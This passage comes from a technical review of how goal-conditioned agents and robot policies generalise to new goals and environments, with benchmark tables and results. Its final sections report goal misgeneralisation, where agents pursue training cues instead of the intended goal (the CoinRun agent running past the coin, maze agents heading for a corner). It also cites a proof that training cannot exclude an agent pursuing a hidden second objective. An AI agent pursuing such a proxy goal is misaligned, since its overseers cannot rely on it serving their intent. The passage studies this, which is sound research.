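| MSG+HER | pessimistic values | 68.5% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| GCSL | imitation with hindsight relabelling | 62.3% | 23.7% | 28.8% |
| BC | plain behavioural cloning | 59.5% | 15.9% | 21.7% |
| DDPG+HER | values without pessimism | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.7% |

Yang and colleagues developed a method called GOAT. Adding hindsight relabelling to behavioural cloning raised success on the 17 shifted tasks from 21.7% to 28.8%, and weighting by advantage raised it to 53.1%. Most of GOAT's remaining gains came from discarding low-advantage actions and giving more weight to rare start–goal pairs.

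These averages combine very different results across tasks. When the arm only had to reach a position, GOAT(τ) succeeded on 100% of the trained goals on the right and 99.9% of the new ones on the left. A policy that ignored its goal could not reach 200 different positions, so control extended almost perfectly to the untrained half. Success at pushing an object fell from 96.2% to 75.6% when the goal moved to the left. In the sliding task, it fell from 77.4% for near goals to 25.1% for far ones. The arm has to hit the puck with the right force and can't correct an error afterwards, so a farther goal requires a kind of hit that the recordings may not include. Far goals are also harder in themselves, and a push from right to left moves the object farther than one that stays on the right.

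### What the theory guarantees

Yang and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how much return a policy loses on the test goals compared with an ideal expert. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · [ imitation error + expert gap + d₁(T, S) + √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m) ].

R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. The imitation error measures how poorly the policy copies the weighted recordings, and the expert gap measures how far those recordings fall short of ideal behaviour. d₁ compares the test distribution T of starts and goals with the training distribution S, and ranges from 0 to 2. The last term shrinks as the number of samples m grows, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from.

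Each part of GOAT is meant to reduce one of these terms. For example, weighting by advantage narrows the expert gap, and relabelling increases m. A second theorem shows that an even spread over starts and goals minimises the worst-case d₁, which is why GOAT gives rare pairs more weight.

However, the bound guarantees nothing for wholly new goals. If every test goal lies outside the training support, d₁ is 2, and the right-hand side exceeds the largest possible loss, R_max / (1 − γ). Reweighting can't fix this, because it can't add goals that the recordings lack. The theory can guide the design of a method, but the evidence for generalisation comes from the experiments.

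### Was pessimism the problem?

Yang and colleagues concluded that pessimism limits generalisation. If training lowers the value of everything unfamiliar, the policy will tend to stay where it has data. Imitation learning doesn't apply this penalty, and if the recorded actions follow a simple rule like "move along g − s", the policy may keep following that rule beyond the data.

Their benchmark supports this only in part. On the nine tasks where only the goal changed, WGCSL succeeded on new goals 70% as often as on trained ones, and so did the pessimistic CQL+HER. WGCSL already had its lead on the trained goals. GoFAR, which also uses weighted imitation, succeeded on new goals only 47% as often as on trained ones. The value-based method without pessimism did worse on new goals than both pessimistic ones.

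Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) tested the role of pessimism more directly in *Generalization in offline RL*. Their simulated two-jointed arm has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. Its shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle in training and can be anywhere on it in the test. They trained networks to reproduce deliberately lowered value estimates. When they lowered the estimates in the same way for all four shoulder positions, the test return rose from 0.76 to 0.99 as the largest reduction grew from 0.01 to 10, ten times the maximum return. When the reductions differed between positions, the test return fell from 0.76 to 0.68 by the time the largest reduction reached 1, although the training return stayed near its maximum.

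This experiment changes the position of the arm instead of the goal, so it doesn't settle whether agents can reach new goals. But it suggests a way to reconcile the results. Recordings that cover only the right half of a table make pessimism strong on the left and weak on the right, and this unevenness may cause the damage. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) lends this some support, finding that offline training is often limited more by how the method derives a policy from the values, and how well that policy generalises in use, than by the values themselves.

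Weighted imitation doesn't always work either. In *Offline Policy Learning via Skill-step Abstraction for Long-horizon Goal-Conditioned Tasks*, Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) tested WGCSL in a maze and a simulated kitchen, with test goals progressively further from the training goals. Its score out of 100 fell from 46.2 to 1.3 in the maze and from 69.6 to 18.3 in the kitchen. These tasks need long sequences of behaviour, and a simple rule like "move along g − s" doesn't solve them. The maze goals were pairs of a start and a target, so the shift there may also have included new pairings of familiar places.

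### Building new goals from familiar parts

Kim and colleagues' method, GLVSA, was much more robust. Between no shift and the largest shift, its score fell from 100 to 66.7 in the maze and from 98.7 to 72.2 in the kitchen. GLVSA first learns *skills*, which are patterns of ten actions, from the recordings. One module then proposes a state to reach ten steps ahead, and another selects the skill that leads there. GLVSA also uses a learned model of the environment to generate imaginary trajectories that branch off from recorded ones, and adds them to the training data.

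The imaginary trajectories turn some new goals into trained ones, so part of the success comes from reducing the shift. Without them, the kitchen score at the largest shift was 57.7, still far above WGCSL's, so the skills must account for much of the improvement. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that training on imagined goals helps cloned policies combine what they already know.

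Netanyahu and colleagues rewrite a new input x, here the goal, as a training example x′, called the *anchor*, plus a difference Δ = x − x′. In the corridor, 13 metres becomes 9 plus 4. The robot has trained on 9 metres and on pairs of goals 4 metres apart, such as 5 and 9, so only the combination is new.

Familiar parts alone don't determine the answer, because "never past 10 metres" still fits all the training data. The method therefore restricts the network to products of the form f(Δ) · g(x′), where f and g output short vectors. "Drive to x" fits this form with vectors of length two:

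x′ + Δ = (1, Δ) · (x′, 1).

The capped rule has a kink wherever x′ + Δ = 10, so no product of short vectors can reproduce it, and the restriction excludes it. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, the error on new inputs is at most a constant times the training error. The proof requires that the true rule has this product form and that training covers the anchors and differences well. It also requires that subtracting one input from another gives a meaningful difference, which is natural for coordinates but doubtful for raw images.

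*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to robots with cameras. A fixed, pretrained vision network turns the images into features that the method can subtract, and the goals are explicit quantities such as an object's target position. A learned selection rule picks the anchor, and the policy outputs a distribution over actions because there may be several good ways to reach a goal. On five simulated manipulation tasks, the policy reached 79% of the goals outside the trained region, 2.63 times the success rate of a comparable standard policy, which therefore reached about 30%. On two real-robot tasks, the gain averaged 32 percentage points. Performance on trained goals stayed about the same.

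A policy can fail on goals beyond the trained range even when the demonstrations contain the necessary information. The same demonstrations can support much better control if the network's structure matches how actions depend on goals.

### When the goals change during learning

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent that keeps practising can adapt to new goals in a world of four connected rooms. For 20,000 episodes, all the goals lay in one room. The experimenters then moved them to the diagonally opposite room without signalling the change to the agent, which kept its policy and stored experience. To reach the new goals, it had to pass through two doorways it had seldom used.

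All six methods got worse at the switch. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which imitates the agent's own relabelled trajectories, was the weakest throughout. Its weighted version never returned to its earlier level. Hindsight relabelling can cause this through a loop:

1. The operator requests a goal g in the new room.
2. The policy has practised only trips to the old room, so it goes there and stops at some position s_T.
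3. Relabelling stores the trip as a success at reaching s_T.
4. Imitation makes the same actions more probable when the goal is s_T. Because the network uses the same weights for all goals, those actions can also remain probable when the goal is g.
5. The next request for the new room therefore leads to the old room again, and adds another example of the same kind.

Every stored label in this loop is correct, since the actions did lead to s_T. But no example shows how to reach g, and the training data does not record the failure to reach it. Weighting by advantage can make this worse, because it favours the actions that reach the old room most efficiently.

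GCSL-NF, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses each trajectory twice. It imitates the trajectory for the relabelled goal, as before. It also checks whether the final state was close to the goal the operator requested, and if not, it lowers the estimated chance that those actions lead to the requested goal. Instead of an external reward, it uses a learned measure of closeness, based on how few steps separate two states in the agent's own trajectories. GCSL-NF was the only method that returned to the level of performance it had before the switch.

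The results, averaged over five training runs, measure the final distance to the requested goal. They show a loss of control, but not whether the agent went to the old room or wandered aimlessly. A second experiment supports the proposed loop more directly. Zhang and colleagues first trained each policy briefly to move right whatever the goal, then let it practise on goals in all directions. GCSL and its weighted version never lost this habit, while GCSL-NF recovered almost fully.

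### A target of a new kind

A new kind of object may have no close neighbours among the trained goals. In *ASPECT*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) trained one agent to pick up a blue box in MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator, and another to pick up a red ball in MiniGrid, a 2D grid world. They then replaced the targets with a yellow duck and a purple box. In a second test, the old target was also present, and the agent had to leave it alone.

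These agents receive no goal input, so nobody can tell them about the new target. ASPECT gets around this by changing what the agent observes. A language model rewrites a description of the scene, giving the new target the old target's name, and an image generator redraws the scene to match. If the old target is also present, the system redraws it as an object that the agent learned to avoid. The original policy then acts on the altered image. The table gives the average number of pick-ups out of ten.

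| Test | Environment | Policy alone: new target | Policy alone: old target | With ASPECT: new target | With ASPECT: old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old target absent | MiniWorld | 2.8 | – | 8.4 | – |
| Old target absent | MiniGrid | 0.0 | – | 9.4 | – |
| Old target present | MiniWorld | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Old target present | MiniGrid | 0.0 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 0.4 |

The policies still had the necessary skill, since they could pick up the duck when it looked like a box, but they lacked a link between the new object and that skill. ASPECT supplies the link from outside. The descriptions it used were accurate because a template generated them from data on each object's type and location. ASPECT also works only if the new object must be handled the same way as the old one.

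### Where failed agents go

The MiniGrid agent never picked up the purple box in either test. It picked up nothing when the red ball, its old goal, was absent, but went for the ball in 7.2 of 10 trials when it was present. A test scene without any trained target can therefore make a policy look broken and hide its tendency to pursue that target.

Agents that receive a goal also show both kinds of failure. In the point task by Yang and colleagues, the pessimistic policy kept to the familiar half of the circle, while the value-based policy without pessimism took paths that served no obvious goal. In the MESA tests, π0.5 often completed the wrong task when the object belonged to a new category. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that such behaviour follows a pattern. It covers agents from more than 100 training set-ups, each tested in more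 than 250 unfamiliar environments. A model based only on how each agent was trained fits their behaviour well.

An agent is most likely to reach a new goal when the goal lies between trained ones in an encoding where neighbouring goals call for similar actions. It can also reach goals beyond the trained range when one simple relation between state and goal gives the right action everywhere, as in the reaching task, but it quickly becomes less reliable when a farther goal needs a different technique. If the goal involves a new kind of object, the agent needs outside knowledge that connects the object to a skill it already has. Without that knowledge, it is likely to pursue a trained goal if one is within reach.

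## Does an agent still reach familiar goals in an unfamiliar environment?

An agent can often reach a familiar goal when only the lighting or wallpaper has changed. It is less reliable when the camera has moved or the robot starts in an unusual pose, and it may fail completely after a hidden change, such as a different set of locked doors. Training in many environments helps if the agent can tell them apart.

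Suppose the delivery robot moves to a second house and someone requests the lounge. The new house can change the robot's job in three ways:

- *Appearance*: The walls are a different colour, or the camera sits higher. The right movements are the same as before, but the robot has to choose them from different images.
- *Layout*: The corridor bends, or a box stands in the way. The robot needs different movements, and the images contain the information to choose them.
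- *Dynamics*: The floor is slippery, or a door is locked. The images may look familiar, but a familiar action has a different result. The robot may have to act before it can find out what has changed.

### Seven changes to familiar tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, changing one feature at a time:

- *Camera*: up to twice as far away, elsewhere on a sphere around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees.
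- *Robot pose*: random changes to the arm's starting joint angles.
- *Instruction*: longer wording, or a description in place of an object's name.
- *Lighting*: a different colour, direction, highlight or shadow.
- *Background*: new textures on the walls, table or floor.
- *Image noise*: blur and other distortions.
- *Layout*: extra objects, or the target object in a new position.

The table gives success rates in per cent.

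| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four task groups | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
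| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| *Average loss, in points* | – | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

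New cameras and new starting poses reduced performance the most. But the sizes of the changes aren't comparable, since there is no common scale for moving a camera and changing a tablecloth. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives the same warning about its own results on this benchmark, where another model scored 61% with new starting poses, 66% with new cameras and about 94% with new lighting or backgrounds.

Some models instead do worse with new lighting than with new cameras. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% with new cameras and 53.5% with new lighting. Newer models are more robust overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 scores 75.4% with new cameras, 77.5% with new poses and 96.9% with new lighting, the same as on the unchanged tasks.

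This robustness may not carry over to other tasks. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven kinds of change to two-armed tasks. On this benchmark, *ΔWAM* reports that π0.5 scores 78.4% on the unchanged tasks, 49.6% with new lighting and 27.6% with new poses.

### Why a new camera is harder than a new light

A robot policy has to convert positions in an image into movements of an arm. If a bowl appears 100 pixels to the left of the gripper, the real distance between them might be 10 centimetres from one camera position and 20 from another. If all the demonstrations came from one camera position, the policy could learn a conversion that works only for that position. New lighting changes the colours in the image but not the positions of objects.

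A camera on the robot's wrist reduces the problem because it moves with the gripper. With new outside viewpoints, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, but they fell to almost zero when both views were blacked out. The wrist view probably explains much of the models' resistance to new lighting too.

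Training on varied viewpoints helps policies handle camera changes. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained with one camera position succeeded 16.8% of the time with new ones. Training on many positions raised this to 74.7%, but success with the original camera fell from 91.1% to 78.7%. A better method rendered each recorded moment from two viewpoints and trained the policy to choose consistent actions for both. This policy succeeded 87.2% of the time with new cameras without losing performance with the original one. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 58.1% to 95.4%, after training on the benchmark's own altered scenes. Camera changes are familiar to a policy after such training, so its score no longer measures how it handles a kind of change absent from training.

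Lighting changes can still hurt performance on real robots. In *ΔWAM*, π0.5's average progress score when moving cooking ingredients fell from 0.73 under normal light to 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green light. Each average covers only three trials, but the drop under green light is large enough to cast doubt on the model's perfect resistance to lighting changes in simulation.

### What reworded instructions can't show

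The ten models lost an average of 25 points when the instructions were reworded, less than for any other change except new backgrounds. Rewording is a nuisance change, which leaves the right behaviour the same, so a policy that ignored its instruction would lose nothing. The relatively small loss therefore does not show that the models understand language well.

Fei and colleagues removed the text instructions to check whether the models used them. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object without them, but its success rate fell almost to zero when the instructions requested a different object in the same scene.

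A large loss is also hard to interpret. π0 lost 33 points when its instructions were reworded, but unfamiliar words could disrupt the arm's movements even if the policy had relied mostly on the scene.

### Clutter, moved objects and unusual poses

The layout scores in the table combine the effects of two changes. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected five of the ten models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target object caused much larger losses. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually lies and didn't reliably locate it from its appearance.

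*StellaVLA* (2026) supports this distinction between knowing the task and knowing the positions. Its policy receives a structured demonstration of the task as an extra input. It scored 23.5 points higher than a similar model when the cameras were new and 14.7 points higher when the poses were new, but only 0.1 points higher when the layouts were new. In the new layouts, the demonstration still showed which steps to take, but its spatial relations no longer matched the scene.

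An unusual starting pose requires arm movements that the demonstrations may not contain. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from altered scenes. Success with new cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with new poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The policy in *ΔWAM* reached 96.2% with new poses without training on any of these altered scenes. *ΔWAM* first trains the policy's video model on 100 hours of other robot video, then fine-tunes the policy on the original demonstrations. The policy learns to predict future video as well as actions, and its training gives extra weight to the parts of the future that the robot's own actions can change. This weighting raised the policy's overall score on the benchmark from 79.0% to 87.8%, though its success rate with new layouts was still only 58.4%.

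The way an agent represents its position can also make a new place seem less familiar than it is. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two *world models*, which predict what will happen after each action, in one room of a four-room grid. They tested the predictions in the other rooms, where actions had the same effects. Errors grew in the new rooms when the input was the agent's position in the whole grid, but stayed much more stable when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles.

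A description like "wall two steps ahead" can apply in any room, but the coordinates of a new room never occurred in training. Mesbah and Wu measured prediction errors rather than success at reaching goals, but an agent that plans with bad predictions will often choose bad actions.

Real robots also lose some ability in new layouts. Curtis, Azulay and Sintov (2024), in *Embodiment-Agnostic Navigation Policy Trained with Visual Demonstrations*, tested a four-legged robot that walks towards a person by following intermediate goals, each at most 2.5 metres ahead. They trained its policy on about an hour of outdoor demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 84% of the hardest outdoor tests, which had several obstacles and a moving person, and in 55% of tests in an unfamiliar indoor setting. About half an hour of indoor demonstrations brought it close to its outdoor level.

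### When the same action has a different result

In the same study, the robot succeeded 80% of the time when someone pushed an obstacle into its path, but only 30% of the time when someone pushed the robot itself. The policy could detect the obstacle with its depth camera and plan around it, but pushing the robot made its body move in ways the demonstrations didn't cover.

Changes that the agent can't observe directly cause a deeper problem. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, studied agents that learn from recordings without task labels and can then pursue many different goals. A leading method, the *Forward–Backward representation* (FB), estimates how much time the agent will spend in any set of states X after taking action a in state s and then following policy π:

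M(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ₊₁ ∈ X | s, a, π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If X is the goal, the agent should choose the action with the highest M. But P depends on how the environment works. When the recordings come from several environments and the method has no information about which environment each one came from, it learns an average across those environments.

Bobrin and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world whose doors and walls change position between episodes. From the same square, the agent must use one door to reach a diamond in some layouts and a different door in others. Suppose exactly one of two doors is open in each episode, and heading for a door is worth 0.9 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked. If each door is open equally often, both have an average value of 0.45, so the agent has no reason to prefer the open one.

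When Bobrin and colleagues trained FB on one layout at a time, nearly all its internal policies chose the right move. After training on the mixture of layouts, the policies chose different moves. On every layout, including those in the training data, the resulting averaged policy was worse than the best policy for that layout.

Their remedy lets the agent identify its surroundings first. A neural network turns a short recording of random movement in the new environment into a vector h that summarises the dynamics. *Belief-FB* uses h as an extra input. *Rotation-FB* does the same and also keeps the policies for different dynamics in separate regions of its internal space, so that they interfere less.

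The table compares scores in training environments with scores in new ones. "FB with label" receives the identity of each training environment as an input. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between columns.

| Method | Random mazes | Walking robot in wind | Manipulation with changed friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20 → 0.10 | 390 → 250 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
| FB with label | 0.92 → 0.08 | 780 → 50 | 0.95 → 0.00 |
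| Belief-FB | 0.76 → 0.45 | 680 → 550 | 0.60 → 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 → 0.55 | 740 → 640 | 0.70 → 0.55 |

The environment label solved the interference in training but was useless in a new environment, which had no familiar label. A summary of the dynamics carried over much better. It helped even when friction was between 0.1 and 0.3 after training on values from 0.4 to 1.0. But to get this summary, the agent needed a recording of random movement about as long as a whole episode, and random movement may reveal too little in more complicated environments.

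### Agents that keep learning after the change

Wibowo and colleagues provide a more precise way to sort these changes. They break one step of interaction into five components, where o is the agent's observation and r its reward:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

A distribution shift can change the starting state, the observation mechanism, the policy as implemented, the dynamics or the reward. A moved camera changes the observation mechanism, p(o | s). New wallpaper or a new layout changes the starting state because it is part of the scene itself.

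One study compared three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one fixed target. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one component and continued training for another 150. Before the change, the success rates were 96% for DQN, 81% for A2C and 73% for PPO. The table gives the average success rate after the change, with the final rate in brackets.

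| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start moves from the bottom edge to the right edge | 55% (48%) | 72% (81%) | 59% (62%) |
| Agent's view shifts by one square in each direction | 44% (61%) | 56% (65%) | 76% (90%) |
| Action scores become coarser through rounding | 87% (77%) | 82% (78%) | 81% (83%) |
| Obstacles start to move | 80% (91%) | 59% (44%) | 46% (40%) |
| Reward sizes change | 75% (68%) | 63% (61%) | 68% (62%) |

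Moving obstacles hurt PPO more than any other change did, but DQN ended close to its earlier level. The shifted view cut DQN's average success from 96% to 44%, while PPO ended above its earlier level. Calling an algorithm "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little without saying which component changed.

These agents had one target and no goal input, so the experiment doesn't directly test subgoal control. It also measures recovery more than immediate robustness, because the reported success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, and the first episode after a change can shift it by at most two percentage points. PPO was still improving when the change came, which may explain why two of its averages rose.

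Policies that stop learning before the change show similar contrasts. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results on a simulated robot hand, in which a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its performance under strong colour changes and 81% under strong camera changes. Another method, SGQN, lost 64% under the colour changes and 43% under the camera changes. In a driving simulator, six of the seven methods trained on highways lost more than 80% of their return on roads with roundabouts and tunnels.

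### Does it help to train in more environments?

When a robot is moved to a real home, the lighting, layout and viewpoint change at once. If two changes have independent effects, and one cuts success from 100% to 80% while the other cuts it from 100% to 60%, success with both will be 48%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the effects were independent. Tests that change one feature at a time may therefore overstate how well a robot will do in a new home.

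Training in many real places can prepare robots to do a familiar task in an unfamiliar one. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people recorded demonstrations of two tasks, pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, in up to 32 environments. Each policy then had to do its task in eight new environments. Performance roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of training environments had a similar proportional effect. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Training in 32 environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations, was enough for about 90% success in new environments with new objects.

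The trend is the same in simulated kitchens, but the highest success rate is lower. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), success on 17 short tasks in ten unfamiliar kitchens was 29.6% after training in 5 kitchens, 39.6% after 25 and 44.7% after 2,500. The sets of 5 and 25 kitchens both had five floor plans, so the first gain came from more visual styles alone. Going from 25 to 2,500 kitchens also raised the number of floor plans to 50, but added only about 5 points.

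*π0.5* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, describes tests in homes the robots had never entered. Its developers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different training examples equal. The robots then put away dishes and laundry, packed a drawer and made a bed in mock homes.

Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained in 104 locations did about as well as a control trained in the test homes. But that result required a broad mixture of other data, including recordings from other robots and images and text from the web. Without that mixture, even a model trained in the test homes did much worse.

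These tests also measured whether the robots picked up the object named in the instruction. The rates of correct selection and successful placement both improved with more locations, and improved faster for familiar categories of object than for new ones. This is stronger evidence about subgoal control than the pouring experiment, where each policy had only one task and received no goal. It suggests that robots trained in varied homes learn which object a request refers to, as well as how to move in an unfamiliar room.

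Training in more environments doesn't help an agent that can't tell them apart. Bobrin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of FB agents. Part of that bound is the worst error from fitting k environments with one set of estimates, which can't shrink as k grows, although extra data may reduce other errors. In their experiments, Belief-FB improved quickly up to about 25 training layouts and then levelled off, while the methods that couldn't identify the layout stayed close to random movement. A robot can see most differences between two homes through its cameras, but not which doors are locked.

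### Language-model agents in new environments

Language models can also act as agents by writing commands, for example to search a website or move through a text-based house. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trains agents in one such environment and tests them in several others. Most did better in the new environments than they had before training, even when those environments required different knowledge and commands. Training in an online shop, a text-based household or a search task gave consistent gains. Still, the agents did much better in their training environment than elsewhere, and some training made them worse in certain new environments.

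Similarity between environments is a poor predictor of transfer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did better in a text-based science laboratory than agents trained on realistic household tasks. Transfer was more closely related to how much information the agent had to process at each step and how much planning the training tasks required. Adding information to each state was enough to improve performance in other environments, and reasoning step by step during training helped preserve it.

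In these studies, the goals change along with the environment, since a science laboratory has different tasks from a box puzzle. The results show that some general skill transfers, but they don't separately measure how well an agent pursues a familiar goal in a new place.

### Lost skill or wrong target?

The clearest capability failures occur when the dynamics change. In the random mazes, the FB agents did no better than moving at random, and Bobrin and colleagues think the agents were probably stuck against obstacles. The four-legged robot's failures after a push also look like capability failures, because it had little training in recovering.

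Failures that occur when objects are moved are harder to classify. A robot that closes its gripper where the bowl used to be is repeating its trained movement in the wrong place. The object-picking test with π0.5 gives better evidence that robots pursue the wrong targets, because it recorded which object the robot chose. Robots trained in fewer homes chose the named object less often, so some of their failures came from poor instruction following and not just clumsy movement.

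A new layout can also reveal that an agent learned a wrong goal that went unnoticed in training. For example, an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun with the coin at the end can run past the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

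## What does an agent pursue when a cue no longer goes with the goal?

The agent often pursues the cue, as when the CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level and misses the coin. Which cue it pursues depends on what the network can easily detect, on the agent's earlier training, and sometimes only on the random seed. Including a few training levels where the cue doesn't go with the goal can prevent the problem, but the number needed varies a lot between tasks.

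### Four games with correct rewards

Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental evidence of this, using modified Procgen games. The reward was correct throughout, so the agents' mistakes didn't come from a badly written objective. Each agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, so it had to learn general skills instead of memorising routes. The researchers then tested the agents on levels that broke one regularity of the training levels, without letting them learn from the change.

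| Game | Source of reward | Regularity in training | Change in the test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | The coin is at the right-hand end, beside a wall | The coin is in a random place | The agent runs to the end and often misses the coin |
| Maze I | Reaching the cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | The agent goes to the top right corner |
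| Maze II | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The goal is both yellow and a line | The maze contains a yellow gem and a red line | The agent goes to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before it opens the last chest |

The agents kept their skills after the change. The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, and the maze agents still found their way through unfamiliar mazes.

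In Keys and Chests, the cue is a useful intermediate step. When keys are scarce, they limit how many chests the agent can open, so an agent that collects every key does well. When keys are plentiful, half of them are useless and collecting them delays the reward, but the agent collected them anyway. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left chests unopened.

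### Did the coin matter at all?

An agent that runs right will often reach the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline that ignores the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%.

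Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. To remove the difference in skill, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin probably had a weak effect on it.

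Armstrong and colleagues also tried to repair the agent. It explored 50 new levels without reward, and an algorithm then generated two candidate objectives that both fitted the original training, "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen objective, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is hard to assess because the algorithm is proprietary to the researchers' company. Still, the experiment illustrates how little information was missing from the original training, since a person supplied it with a single choice between two objectives.

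### A few exceptions in training

The simplest remedy is to break the link between the cue and the goal during training. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with a different share of the coins placed at random. Placing just 2% at random made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more.

Small variations didn't work as well in Maze I. The cheese could lie anywhere within a region around the top right corner, and the experimenters made that region larger from one agent to the next. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese when the region is small, so it loses little reward. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level can lose the whole reward.

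### The actor and the critic learn different things

The agents in these games have two outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates guide the actor's learning, so one might expect both to have learned the same wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues gave the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, but the actor ran on through it all 114 times it got that far. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall or come back.

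The critic had learned something like "be at the wall", while the actor had learned "move right". An agent's value estimates therefore don't reliably predict where it will go. An actor could pursue a wrong goal even when its critic has learned the right values.

A network can also respond to both the goal and the cue. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes experiments that change a network's internal activity as the agent moves through a maze. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference the cheese makes to that activity, caused the agent to ignore the cheese. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the agent more strongly towards the top right corner. The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so the vector seems to encode a particular location more than cheese in general.

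### What does this imply for agents that take requests?

None of these agents received a goal as input. The CoinRun agent, for example, had the same reward rule in every episode and no instruction to get the coin. The experiments therefore show which objectives a reward leaves undetermined, but not directly how an agent treats a requested subgoal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this problem. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the second objective is very bad for the first. If training guarantees only that the agent is capable and performs optimally in training, it may produce an agent that pursues the second objective. In the proof, an agent that is capable at the second objective everywhere also performs optimally on the first throughout training,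 so nothing in training rules it out. The result shows that such an agent is possible, but not how likely it is.

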